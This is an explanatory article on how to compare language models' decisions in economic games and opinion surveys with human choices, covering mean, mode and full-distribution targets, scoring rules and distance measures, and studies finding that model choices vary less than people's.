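# Should AI decisions match the average human or the whole range of human choices?

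## What does it mean for a model to choose like people?

Researchers increasingly give AI language models the same decision tasks that economists and psychologists give to human subjects, such as games about dividing money, survey questions, and choices between two jobs, and compare the model's answers with the human ones. People facing the same task choose differently, so the comparison needs a standard. A model might match the average of the human choices, the most common choice, or, over many runs, the full range of choices in the right proportions. A model that meets one of these standards often fails another, and the right standard depends partly on what the model is for.

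### The dictator game

The dictator game illustrates the problem. One player (the dictator) receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. In the version in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026), the dictator must divide $100, and "the other player simply receives your choice." Dictators who care only about their own earnings keep everything.

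*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) pooled the results of more than a hundred published experiments. On average, dictators gave away about 28% of the money. About 36% of them gave nothing, 17% split the sum equally and 5% gave all of it. Together, these groups make up about 58% of dictators, and nobody in them gave an amount close to the average.

Zhang and Ortmann (2014), in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments*, repeated Engel's analysis and found it robust, with one exception. Some experimenters let the dictator take money from the other player as well as give it. Engel found no statistically significant effect of that option, but Zhang and Ortmann found that it lowers giving. The 28% is therefore an average over different versions of the game as well as over different people.

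### Mean, median, mode and spread

An invented example with roughly the same shape as Engel's data makes the arithmetic easier. Suppose that people who divide $100 behave as follows.

| Gift ($) | 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people (invented) | 35% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 5% |

These shares of human subjects choosing each option make up the human distribution for the task. The mean, or average, is $27.50, a gift that nobody in the example makes. The median is $30, the amount given by the person in the middle if everyone lined up from least to most generous. The mode, or modal choice, is the most common one, here $0. The spread is how widely the choices vary. A common measure of spread is the standard deviation, which here is about $26, almost as large as the mean.

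Populations with the same mean and mode can still differ in spread. If 72.5% of people in another population gave nothing and 27.5% gave everything, the mean would again be $27.50 and the mode $0, but no one would give an amount in between.

Suppose three models play this game. The mean model always gives $27.50, and the mode model always gives $0. The sampling model draws each gift at random from the human distribution, so in 100 runs it gives nothing about 35 times and $20 about ten times, for example. For a hundred human dictators, the mean model predicts the total gift correctly, at $2,750, but it also predicts that no recipient will get nothing, when 35 do. The mode model matches the most common human choice but predicts a total of $0. The sampling model estimates both the total and the number of recipients who get nothing well over many runs, but in any single run it may give away everything,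 as a few people do.

### Other games and other kinds of question

Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, used five further games that recur throughout this research.

- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of some money and a responder either accepts it or rejects it, and after a rejection neither player gets anything.
- In the trust game, an investor passes some money to a banker, the amount triples on the way, and the banker decides how much to return.
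- In the public goods game, each of four players decides how much money to put into a common project, and every player receives half of the total contributions.
- In the bomb risk game, a player opens as many of 100 boxes as they like and earns money for each one, but loses it all if one of those boxes holds the hidden bomb.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect; the pair earns most if both cooperate, but a player does better by defecting on a partner who cooperates.

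Human choices in these games usually form several peaks instead of one, as Mei and colleagues found in data from tens of thousands of players, most of them college and high school students. (Other groups of people may choose differently.)

The three summaries do not all apply to every task. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, about 45% of the human players cooperated. That figure is a kind of mean, and it also describes the whole distribution because everyone else defected, but a single player can only cooperate or defect. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) uses a survey question from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York about what a household would do with 10% more income. Its seven possible answers include saving all of the money, spending or donating all of it, and paying down debts. These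 answers have no natural order, so they have no mean or median, and the only possible targets are the most common answer and the full set of shares for each answer.

### How a language model produces a choice

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds the token to the text and repeats the process. When the next token names an option in a task, such as "A" or "B" in a survey, the probabilities of those tokens are the model's option probabilities. They determine how often the model picks each answer.

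A setting called temperature changes the options' probabilities before the software picks one. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures shift probability towards the most likely options, and at 0 the software always picks the top one. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together. If a model's probabilities exactly matched the invented human distribution, and each gift were a single token, its choices would change with temperature like this (shares are rounded).

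| Temperature | $0 | $20 | $30 | $40 | $50 | $100 | Mean gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 18% | 1% | $18.30 |
| 1 | 35% | 10% | 15% | 15% | 20% | 5% | $27.50 |
| 2 | 25% | 13% | 16% | 16% | 19% | 10% | $33.20 |

So the same model is the sampling model at a temperature of 1 and the mode model at 0. Changing the temperature also moves the average, so a researcher who raises it to get more variety may make an accurate average inaccurate.

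Other settings cut off unlikely options. One of them, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. With that total at 80%, the invented distribution would lose everyone who gives $20 or $100. Saxena and colleagues used this value with Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. For runs with step-by-step reasoning off, they followed the developer's recommendation of a top-p of 0.8 and a temperature of 0.7. Many researchers leave the provider's defaults in place, as Jackson and colleagues did with the April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Any published measurement of how much a model varies therefore depends on the settings as well as the model.

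Training also affects how a model chooses. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Given the instructions for the dictator game, a base model continues them as some writer might have, and different writers would have continued them differently. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of instructions carried out well and on human judgements about which answers are better. This produces a post-trained model, which some papers call "aligned" or "instruction-tuned". The assistants that the public uses are post-trained. The second stage of training rewards good answers, and a good answer to one user need not vary from run to run as choices vary from person to person.

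Besides sampling a model's answers, researchers can learn its distribution by reading the option probabilities directly, where the provider reveals them, or by asking the model to write out the percentage of some group that would give each answer, which yields a stated distribution. The results of these methods can differ sharply. In an example from *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model correctly described the human answers to a question as split 70% to 30%, but its own repeated answers did not reproduce such splits. Saxena and colleagues also tested a decision model, a newer kind of system that writes no text and returns a probability for each option on a fixed list.

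### One model a hundred times, or a hundred people

Suppose an experimenter asks a hundred people to play the dictator game once each, and runs one model on it a hundred times. Both methods yield a hundred gifts, but the gifts vary for different reasons. Human gifts vary because people differ (between-person variation) and because the same person might choose differently on another day (within-person variation). The model's runs share the same trained network and the same instructions, and differ only in the random draw.

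Mei and colleagues ran two versions of ChatGPT through each game 30 times, and the one based on GPT-4 split the money equally every time it played the dictator game. A person who always splits equally would produce the same record, and nobody would think that person strange. They concluded that a gap between the distribution of the model's choices and that of people's choices is uninformative in itself, since one describes a single subject and the other a crowd. That is right if the question is whether the model behaves like *a* person, but it does not help a researcher who wants to use the 30 runs in place of 30 people.

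Researchers who want to simulate a crowd usually give the model a different persona on each call, such as a 45-year-old married nurse in Ohio, and collect the answers. This method, known as silicon sampling, has a weakness: each persona describes many people, and they disagree with one another. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested a model on 100 opinion questions from American surveys, collecting 50 answers for each pairing of a persona with a question. In 57% of the pairings, the model gave the same answer all 50 times. That is far too little variation to represent everyone who fits a persona, though it might be fine if each persona stood for one person with firm views.

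*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) measured how much the answers of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, varied when it was given an identical prompt repeatedly. This variation was about 12% of the variation in human answers that the persona's characteristics could not predict. The percentage was lowest for questions on life satisfaction, at 4.5%, and highest for loyalty towards leaders, at 31.5%. Asking the model more times gives a steadier estimate of what it tends to answer for that persona, but does not supply the missing differences between people.

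Some models fall much further short of human variability than others. *CogGym* (2026) found that, at a sampling temperature of 1, repeated answers from GPT-5.2 showed 72% of the variability among human participants, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus.

A model could match the full range of human choices in every game and still not reproduce how individual people behave, because a person's tendencies carry over from one game to the next. Someone who avoids risk in the bomb game may also hesitate to invest in the trust game. Independent runs of a model lack this connection, so a run that gives nothing as dictator isn't linked to any particular run of the trust game. Jackson and colleagues therefore treat matching the distribution and matching individuals as separate problems. They first match the distribution of human choices within each game. Then, for each of 1,734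 people who had played at least five roles, they look for a single description that fits all of that person's choices.

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans* (2026) warns that agreement between human and model choices alone does not show that the same mechanism produced them. In that study, the models' choices were consistent with maximizing some measure of value, but their sensitivity to prices lacked the instability found in people. "Choosing like people" is a claim about behaviour in particular tasks, and it can hold in one task but fail when a price or a rule changes.

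### Three uses of a model

People want models that choose like humans for at least three purposes. The first is to stand in for human subjects. A researcher might want to know how a hundred people would play the dictator game without recruiting them, or an economist might fill a simulated economy with artificial households. Saxena and colleagues have this use in mind and point out that differences between people can drive what happens in an economy.

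A model can also act for a user by dividing a sum of money, negotiating a price or choosing a supplier, and its choice takes effect without the user making it. Finally, a model can advise a user who then decides alone, for example on how much to give. Mei and colleagues had both roles in mind when they argued for studying how AI systems behave before people entrust them with "pilot or co-pilot seats".

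The right target may differ between these uses, and perhaps between tasks within the same use. Announcing the ChatGPT results for the University of Michigan, Jared Wadley suggested that the chatbot's unusual generosity could make people more willing to trust it with negotiation, dispute resolution or caregiving. He considered its narrow range of preferences a limitation in product design, policymaking and education, where the diversity of human preferences matters.

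## Which scores reward the average, the most common choice or the full spread?

A score reduces the comparison between a model's choices and people's to one number. Different scores reward different strategies. One is highest for a model that always gives the average, another for a model that always gives the most common amount, and another for a model that varies as people do. Choosing a score therefore means choosing a target, but papers often don't state the target.

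### Scoring one choice at a time

The simplest scores compare a model's answer with each person's answer and average the results. Suppose a model has to guess what the next person will give in the invented dictator game data, where 35% of people give nothing and the average gift is $27.50.

Squared error is the square of the gap between the guess and the gift. For a model that always makes the same guess, the average works out as

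average squared error = variance of the human gifts + (guess − mean)²

where the variance is the square of the standard deviation. The guess has no effect on the variance, so the best a model can do is to bring the second term to zero by guessing the mean.

Absolute error is the distance between the guess and what each person gave, without squaring. Raising the guess by a dollar brings it a dollar closer to everyone who gave more and takes it a dollar further from everyone who gave less. Moving the guess towards the side with more people therefore lowers the total error until the guess reaches the median, $30.

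Accuracy is the share of people whose choice the model matches exactly. Near misses earn nothing, so the best guess is the mode, $0.

| Model | Average squared error | Average absolute error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean model (always $27.50) | 658.75 | $20.75 | 0% |
| Median model (always $30) | 665.00 | $20.50 | 15% |
| Mode model (always $0) | 1,415.00 | $27.50 | 35% |
| Sampling model (draws from the human distribution) | 1,317.50 | $27.35 | 22% |

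The sampling model reproduces the human distribution perfectly but doesn't come first in any column. Its squared error is twice the variance of the human gifts, because its own gifts vary just as much and independently of them. A model that reproduces the spread of human choices is therefore a poor choice for predicting individuals, and it should not be judged by how well it does so if the aim is to match that spread.

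Accuracy can also make a model look well matched to people when its answers are much less varied than theirs. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, give the example of an American survey question on whether a person must believe in God to be good and moral. In the survey, 54.8% of respondents called such belief important and 45.2% did not. A model that always answers "important" gets full marks if only the most common answer counts, though it never gives the answer of nearly half the respondents.

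The log score (short for logarithmic) does reward the full distribution. It applies to a model that assigns a probability to each option before the person chooses, and it equals the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the option the person then picked. If a share p of people choose an option to which the model gives probability q, the average score is the sum of p × log q over all options. It falls short of the best possible average by

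sum over options of p × log(p / q)

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when q equals p for every option. So a model gets the top score only by reporting the human shares.

On the invented distribution, with natural logarithms, a model that matches the human shares exactly scores −1.64. A model that spreads its probability evenly over the six amounts scores −1.79. One that puts 90% on $0, the most common choice, and 2% on each of the other amounts scores −2.58, far worse than the even spread. The mode model scores minus infinity because it gives no probability to amounts that some people give.

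(Squared error rewards the full distribution too if it is applied to the probabilities instead of the choices. Forecasters call that version the Brier score. A paper that reports "squared error" may therefore be aiming at the mean or at the whole distribution, depending on what it squared.)

The infinite penalty is awkward in practice. Meister and colleagues compare two distributions over three options, 60%, 35% and 5% against 60%, 40% and 0%. The divergence of the second from the first is infinite, though most people would call them nearly identical. Zeros are common in this kind of data, since a model asked for percentages may well write 0% and a small group of respondents may leave an option unused. Most researchers who compare whole distributions use a distance that stays finite.

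### Two distances, two rankings

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

total variation = ½ × sum over options of |p − q|

Total variation distance is the share of the model's choices that would have to change for the two distributions to match. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. In the three-option example, it is 0.05.

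It takes no account of how far apart the options are. Wasserstein distance does. It treats each distribution as a pile of probability laid out along the scale and measures the least average distance by which the probability has to move to turn one pile into the other. The calculation uses cumulative shares, meaning the share of choices at or below a given point:

Wasserstein distance = sum over gaps between neighbouring amounts of (width of the gap) × |difference in cumulative shares|

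For the mode model, the cumulative share is 100% at $0. Among people, it is 35% from $0 up to $20, then 45% up to $30, 60% up to $40, 75% up to $50 and 95% up to $100. The distance is 20 × 0.65 + 10 × 0.55 + 10 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.25 + 50 × 0.05 = $27.50.

The table adds one more model, which gives each of the six amounts equally often.

| Model | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
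| Mean model | 1.00 | $20.75 |
| Median model | 0.85 | $20.50 |
| Mode model | 0.65 | $27.50 |
| Even model | 0.22 | $12.50 |
| Sampling model | 0 | $0 |

Total variation and the Wasserstein measure rank the mean model and the mode model in opposite order. Nobody in the example gives $27.50, so the mean model has no overlap with the human choices and gets the worst possible total variation. It does better than the mode model on the Wasserstein measure because $27.50 is not far from most of the amounts people give.

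The reversal follows from what happens when a model always makes the same choice. All of its probability sits at one point, so its Wasserstein distance is the average distance between that point and the human choices, which is the absolute error from the first table. Its total variation distance is one minus its accuracy. Both distances are lowest for a model that matches the whole human distribution, but among models that never vary, Wasserstein distance is lowest for the one that picks the median human choice, and total variation is lowest for the one that picks the most common choice. This matters because many models hardly vary, as later evidence shows.

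Small shifts show the same difference. A model that gave $49 wherever people give $50, and matched them otherwise, would have a total variation of 0.20 and a Wasserstein distance of 20 cents. The Wasserstein distance is surely more sensible for money. Total variation is the usual choice for answers with no natural order, because they have no scale along which to measure a shift.

The even model contains no information about people, yet it scores better on both distances than every model that never varies. A low distance therefore means little unless it is compared with the distance a blind guess would get.

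### The behavioural Turing test

Mei and colleagues also scored ChatGPT with what they describe as a Turing test. In the better-known Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation. Three AI systems passed that test in Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. The behavioural version, which has no conversation or human judge, works as follows for each role in each game.

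1. Draw one choice at random from the model's runs and one from the human players.
2. Look up how common each of the two choices is among the human players.
3. The more common choice wins, as the one that looks more typically human. If both are equally common, the result is a tie.
4. Repeat many times (the human benchmark used 10,000 draws) and report the shares of wins, ties and losses.

On the invented distribution, the mode model ties when the human opponent also gives nothing, which happens 35% of the time, and wins the other 65%. A real person drawn from the same distribution wins about 37% of the time, loses equally often and ties in the rest. The sampling model also wins about 37% of the time because it behaves just as people do. The mean model loses every round.

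A model can beat people at this test by being less varied than they are. Mei and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model playing the most common human choice always wins or ties. They add that the result would flip if the judge also knew how the model behaves, because any gift other than $0 must then have come from the person. They preferred a judge without that knowledge because they thought it was closer to what Turing described.

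In their results, GPT-4 offered an equal split, the most common human offer, every time it was the proposer in the ultimatum game. It won 66.1% of those rounds, tied 33.9% and lost none. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated in about 92% of first rounds, while a small majority of people defect. It won 3.8% in that game and lost 50.3%. Had it defected every time, it would have won about 45% and never lost. Averaged over the games, GPT-4 won 45.2% of rounds and lost 31.3%, while GPT-3.5 won 30.0% and lost 45.3%. A human player won 39.5% and lost 39.5%.

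*How Different AI Chatbots Behave?* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2024) ran the same test on models from five companies, using the versions available in July 2024 and 50 answers per game. These models are now old, but the study is still useful because it reports a distance alongside the test results. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had the highest win rate, 46.4%, compared with 39.5% for a human. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro had the lowest of the five flagship models, 29.9%, partly because it often offered $90 or more of the $100 in the ultimatum game. But their Wasserstein distances from the human players were almost the same, 22.28 for Llama and 22.24 for Gemini. All five flagships had distances between 20.46 and 24.02, in games whose scales mostly run from 0 to about 100.

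The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, was closest to people, with a distance of 17.24. Xie and colleagues attributed this to its relatively diverse choices. They introduced the distance because the Turing test checks whether a model can pass for a single player, and they concluded that none of the chatbots came near the human distribution. A high win rate in the Turing test is evidence that a model makes common choices, but not that it would make uncommon ones as often as people do.

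### Three ways to read a model's distribution

A distance compares two distributions, and the model's distribution depends on how a researcher measures it. Meister and colleagues compared three methods. The researcher can read the probabilities the model assigns to the options, ask the model to state the distribution, or count the answers when the model writes 30 in a row, as if 30 members of the group were replying.

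To rule out ignorance of the right answer, they first told GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) the exact probability that a biased coin would land heads, then asked it to simulate a flip. A correct simulation would give the token "H" that same probability, but GPT-4's option probabilities were far off. Its stated distribution and the proportions in its sequences of 30 flips were both much closer to the true bias.

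In the main experiment, the model had to reproduce a given group's answers to opinion questions. The questions came from American surveys broken down by party, sex and race, international surveys broken down by country, and a new dataset in which 346 people each rated 26 of 235 books by how likely they were to read them. Sometimes the model received only the group's name, and sometimes it also received five related questions with the group's real answers. The figures below are average total variation distances from the human answers, so lower is better.

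| Model | Stated distribution | Written sequence | Option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

An even split over the options scores 0.363. Every stated distribution and every written sequence beat that score, and every set of option probabilities did worse. GPT-4 does much better or much worse than an even split, depending only on which of these three outputs the researcher uses.

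Much of GPT-4's error came from putting too much probability on a few options. When Meister and colleagues flattened its option probabilities by raising the temperature, its distance from the human answers fell from 0.550 to 0.273. For Llama 3 70B, the distance fell only from 0.495 to 0.469, so its probabilities must have been wrong in ways that flattening does not fix. These are best-case results, because the researchers used the human answers to choose the temperature.

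The knowledge-to-simulation gap is the percentage by which a model's distance from the human distribution grows when it has to produce samples instead of stating the distribution. It ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Claude 3 Opus, which stated the most accurate distributions of the five models. Part of this gap is due to chance. Thirty draws from the true human distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average, so even a model that sampled perfectly from its own stated percentages would have scored somewhat worse on its samples.

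The paper also reports a baseline called majority vote, which it describes as putting all the probability on the most common human answer. The text gives it as 0.707 and the table as 0.712, but neither figure seems to fit that description. Under that definition, the distance is one minus the share of people who gave the top answer. The book ratings have four options and a printed value of 0.700, so the top rating would have to hold only 30% of raters on average. Shares that even can differ from an even split by at most 0.15 (as with 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%), yet the paper puts the distance of the even split at 0.223. The average share of Democrats who chose "very unlikely" was 33%, already above that 30%. The baseline was probably computed in some other way, so it is safer not to rank models against it.

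The researchers made a more informative comparison by asking crowd workers to estimate how a group had answered the American survey questions and the book questions. The workers' estimates were off by 0.250 on average, and GPT-4's stated distributions by 0.204. Meister and colleagues did not find this encouraging. People are known to be poor judges of what their political opponents think, and nobody would accept a survey in which respondents guessed each other's opinions.

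They advise asking the model for percentages and letting ordinary software draw the samples. This makes sense for a simulated survey, where only the output matters. It doesn't help in judging a model that acts for someone, because what that model does depends on its own probability of choosing each option, not on how accurately it can describe people.

### When the description and the behaviour disagree

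In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) gave three open models, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B, questions from the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions, and asked each model to answer as a typical respondent from a given country. On 37% of the questions, averaged over the models, the answer with the highest stated percentage differed from the answer with the highest option probability. A model always gives the latter at a temperature of 0, so on those questions it would not give the answer it had described as the most common in the country.

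The two readings also differ in how evenly probability is spread across the options. Liu and colleagues measured this with normalized entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely.

| Distribution | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|
| Human answers | 0.77 |
| Models' stated distributions | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| Models' option probabilities | 0.17 to 0.51 |

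These figures are for prompts that named no country. People's answers were fairly spread out. The models described them as slightly more spread out than they were, but the models' own answers were far more concentrated.

The researchers compared models with countries using a score based on Wasserstein distance. The score is 1 minus the distance divided by its largest possible value, so 1 is a perfect match. When the prompt named the country, stated distributions scored between 0.84 and 0.88 and option probabilities between 0.77 and 0.80. But when the researchers looked only at the top answer, with partial credit for being close, neither method was clearly better. Stated distributions mostly capture how widely opinion is spread, and are hardly better than option probabilities at picking the most popular answer.

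This produces some strange rankings. When OLMo-3.1-32B stated a distribution without being told a country, Mongolia was the second-closest match of the 66 countries, just behind the United States, although the model has seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolia ranked so high because its survey answers are close to an even split, and the model's stated distributions are also flat.

| Country | OLMo-3.1-32B's stated distribution | Even split | Difference |
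|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.892 | 0.800 | 0.092 |
| Mongolia | 0.888 | 0.863 | 0.025 |
| Myanmar | 0.767 | 0.750 | 0.017 |

The model does little better than a blind guess for Mongolia, despite its apparent knowledge of the country, but clearly better than one for the United States. A study that ranks groups by distance alone will tend to find that models best represent the groups whose members are most evenly divided.

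Liu and colleagues propose a different correction. They mix the two readings, giving weight w to the option probabilities and 1 − w to the stated distribution. They choose w to keep the mixture close to the stated distribution, with a penalty whenever its top answer differs from the model's own. They tested this on Meister and colleagues' three kinds of questions with six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The top answer matched the model's own on 71.6% of questions for the stated distribution and 95.6% for the mixture. But the mixture was further from the human answers, with a total variation distance of 0.338 compared with 0.288. With the same weights applied to the World Values Survey, Mongolia dropped from second place to tenth for OLMo and by about 11 places on average across the models.

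The mixture is a compromise, so its usefulness depends on the purpose. The stated distribution gives the best estimate of what a group thinks because it is closer to the human answers. The option probabilities are better for predicting what the model will do, since the mixture gives the right top answer but the wrong frequencies for the rest. Liu and colleagues rank the methods by agreement rate minus distance, weighted equally, and the mixture ranks first because it was built to serve both aims.

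The choice of distance affects even this comparison. With Wasserstein distance instead of total variation, the mixture's lead over the plain option probabilities shrank, and the option probabilities scored slightly better in 5 of 18 combinations of model and question set. The option on which a model concentrates is usually next to the most common human answer, and Wasserstein distance treats a shift to a neighbouring option as a small difference. On a five-point scale, it therefore reveals less of a model's lack of variety than total variation does.

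### When the human benchmark is itself a small sample

All of these distances treat the human shares as known, but the shares are measured from a limited number of people and can be far from the true ones when that number is small. If a population is split exactly 50/50 on a question and ten annotators answer it, they will split five to five only about a quarter of the time. On average, the measured share will be off by about 12 percentage points. The average error falls to 4 points with 100 annotators and to a little over 1 point with 1,000.

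A model that reported the true 50/50 split would still show an average total variation distance of 0.12 when compared with ten annotators. Averaging over many questions does not remove this error, because a distance cannot fall below zero and so sampling error can only raise it for such a model.

Scores based on the most common answer can also be unreliable when the sample is small and opinion is closely divided. On the question about belief in God, where the true split was close to 55/45, a group of ten respondents would have the wrong majority about 27% of the time and be tied another 23%. A model that always gave the true majority answer would therefore often be marked wrong.

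The book ratings that Meister and colleagues collected show how much this can matter. Each book had only about 18 ratings per group, spread over four options, so even a model that knew the true shares would miss the measured ones by roughly 0.16. The even split missed by 0.223, only about 0.06 more. The best model scored 0.207 when given real answers about similar books, and no model beat the even split under any of the three readings when given only the name of the group. Meister and colleagues took the poor results as a sign that tastes in books are harder to simulate than political opinions. That may be true, but the benchmark is so noisy that even a good model could hardly have scored much better than the even split.

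The simplest remedy is to report the score that a new sample of people of the same size would get against the benchmark, along with the score for an even split across the options. The log score has the advantage of using each person's choice directly, without first estimating shares, so a small sample makes the average score less precise but does not bias it against a model that has the shares right.

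## Do models' decisions vary less than people's?

In most published comparisons, models' decisions vary less than people's. A model that faces the same decision many times tends to repeat its choice, where different people would choose differently. There are exceptions, and much of the research behind this claim shows instead that a model's average choice is more generous or more cooperative than people's. That is a separate finding, because a model's average can match or differ from the human average however much its choices vary.

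### Advice on everyday dilemmas

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) tests 25 models. The researchers took statements from psychological questionnaires about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness. They had Google's Gemini 3 turn them into short requests for advice, each with two possible courses of action. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a discounted trip to Iceland but hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Three annotators checked each request, and 2,262 passed. For each of those, ten more annotators from a pool of 550 people, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, chose the better action.

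Each model answered every dilemma 20 times at a temperature of 1, and another model sorted the answers by the action they recommended. In each dilemma, one action shows more of the trait in question, for example by being more impulsive. The researchers define the distributional gap as

distributional gap = |share of people who chose that action − share of the model's answers that recommended it|

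With only two options, this gap is the same as total variation distance. If people split five to five and a model recommends the same action all 20 times, the gap is 0.5, the largest possible for an even split. Many of the models came close to 0.5 on the most divisive dilemmas, and for most of them the gap shrank as people agreed more.

The researchers also measured agreement, the share of answers that favour the more popular of the two actions, which ranges from 50% for an even split to 100% when all the answers are the same. On dilemmas where people were split about evenly, agreement among a single model's answers averaged more than 91%. All 25 models showed much higher agreement than people did on divisive dilemmas.

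One person with firm views would produce the same record, as Mei and colleagues pointed out about ChatGPT in the dictator game. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore also matched the ten annotators with a pool of ten large models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, taking one answer from each. Agreement in this pool never fell below 83%, even where people were evenly divided. Ten coin flips would average about 62% agreement. So a user who asks a second chatbot will usually get the same advice.

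The prompt may have added to the effect. It limited replies to two sentences and required the model to recommend exactly one action. Without that requirement, most models frequently replied that either action could be right. Forcing a recommendation can turn a slight leaning into the same firm advice every time. Human annotators could answer that the two actions were about equally good, but they did so only 7% of the time, and leaving out those votes did not change the main results. The researchers compare their prompt to a user who insists on a clear answer. Their figures describe what models recommend when they have to choose one action, and ordinary conversations probably contain more hedging.

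### Dilemmas on which people agree

If nearly everyone prefers the same action, a model that always recommends it has about the right spread. What matters then is whether the model picks the right side. Taubenfeld and colleagues call this directional alignment and count a model as aligned on a dilemma if

(human share − 0.5) × (model share − 0.5) > 0

which means that both shares are on the same side of one half. Suppose nine out of ten people favour an action. A model that recommends it in 12 of 20 answers is directionally aligned, despite a distributional gap of 0.3. A model that recommends it in 8 of 20 is not.

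On dilemmas where at least 80% but fewer than 90% of people agreed, even the strongest models disagreed with the majority in 15 to 20% of cases. Models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often did little better than chance. Some models also went against larger majorities. Grok 4 recommended booking the Iceland trip immediately, which all ten annotators rejected. Claude Sonnet 4 advised a manager who was terrified of layoffs to admit that fear to an equally frightened team, though 90% of the annotators preferred to hide it.

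Taubenfeld and colleagues regard these misses as departures from clear social norms, but individual people depart from the majority about as often. When annotators split eight to two, an annotator picked at random would disagree with the majority 20% of the time. Some of the apparent consensus is also due to chance, since ten people drawn from an evenly divided population would split eight to two about 9% of the time.

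The models' unpopular advice is distributed differently from people's. On each of these dilemmas, a minority of people gives the unpopular advice, whereas a model that never varies gives it to everyone who asks about certain dilemmas and to nobody who asks about the rest.

### A game in which players ought to vary

Unlike advice, which has no agreed right answer, a game has rules and payoffs and can have a best move. If models vary less than people in a game, the reason may be that they have found that move and people have not. The 11–20 money request game is a good test of this explanation because no single move is best.

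Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20. Asking for 20 guarantees 20 shekels. If the other player is likely to ask for 20, it is better to ask for 19, and if the other player has thought of that too, it is better to ask for 18. Economists call the number of such steps a player's level of reasoning, so 20 is level 0 and 17 is level 3.

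Any request that everyone makes can be beaten (except 11, which no one would make if everyone else did, because asking for 20 pays more). In equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy, requests must therefore vary. A player who asks for k shekels earns, on average,

k + 20 × (share of players who ask for k + 1)

Asking for 20 always earns 20, so every other request that players make must also earn 20 on average. This means 5% of players ask for 20, 10% for 19, 15% for 18, 20% for 17, 25% for 16 and 25% for 15.

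In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) ran this game 1,000 times on each of eight models between February and April 2024, using a new session each time. They compared the results with those of 108 people in the experiment that introduced the game. People typically requested 17. Requests from all the advanced models except GPT-3.5 tended to be 19 or 20, and for some models the request was the same in more than 98% of sessions. Each model's distribution of requests differed from the human one by more than chance could explain. The researchers used a temperature of 0.5 but report roughly the same results at 1.

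These models' choices matched neither people's choices nor theoretical predictions. Their uniformity in this game can't come from having worked out the best strategy, because a player whose opponents always ask for 19 can ask for 18 and collect 38 shekels.

GPT-4's and Claude 3 Opus's requests also stayed the same in a variant of the game where a player who asks for 20 gets the bonus if the other player asks for 11. This rule makes 20 more attractive, and people respond by asking for 19 more often.

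GPT-3.5 was a clear exception, with requests that covered every level of reasoning and varied more than people's did. But its distribution still differed significantly from theirs, so it was no closer to being a faithful substitute for people.

### Models as fixed-depth reasoners

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested whether any combination of settings would make a model's choices match the human distribution. The 360 combinations covered six sizes of Alibaba's open Qwen 2.5 models (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), base and post-trained versions, five temperatures, two levels of numerical precision and three ways of framing the task.

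One of the two games was a guessing game called the beauty contest, in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. People's guesses average about 37 and form several clusters, which reflect different numbers of reasoning steps. Each model's guesses were concentrated on one or two numbers. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, guessed 44.44 (two-thirds of two-thirds of 100) at every temperature, with a standard deviation of about 0.001.

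The other was a ten-round public goods game in which each player had 20 tokens per round. Teo compared the models with 96 people in St. Gallen, Switzerland, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This distance is the largest gap between two sets of cumulative shares, and it runs from 0 to 1. The average distance was between 0.40 and 0.52 for every model size. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly.

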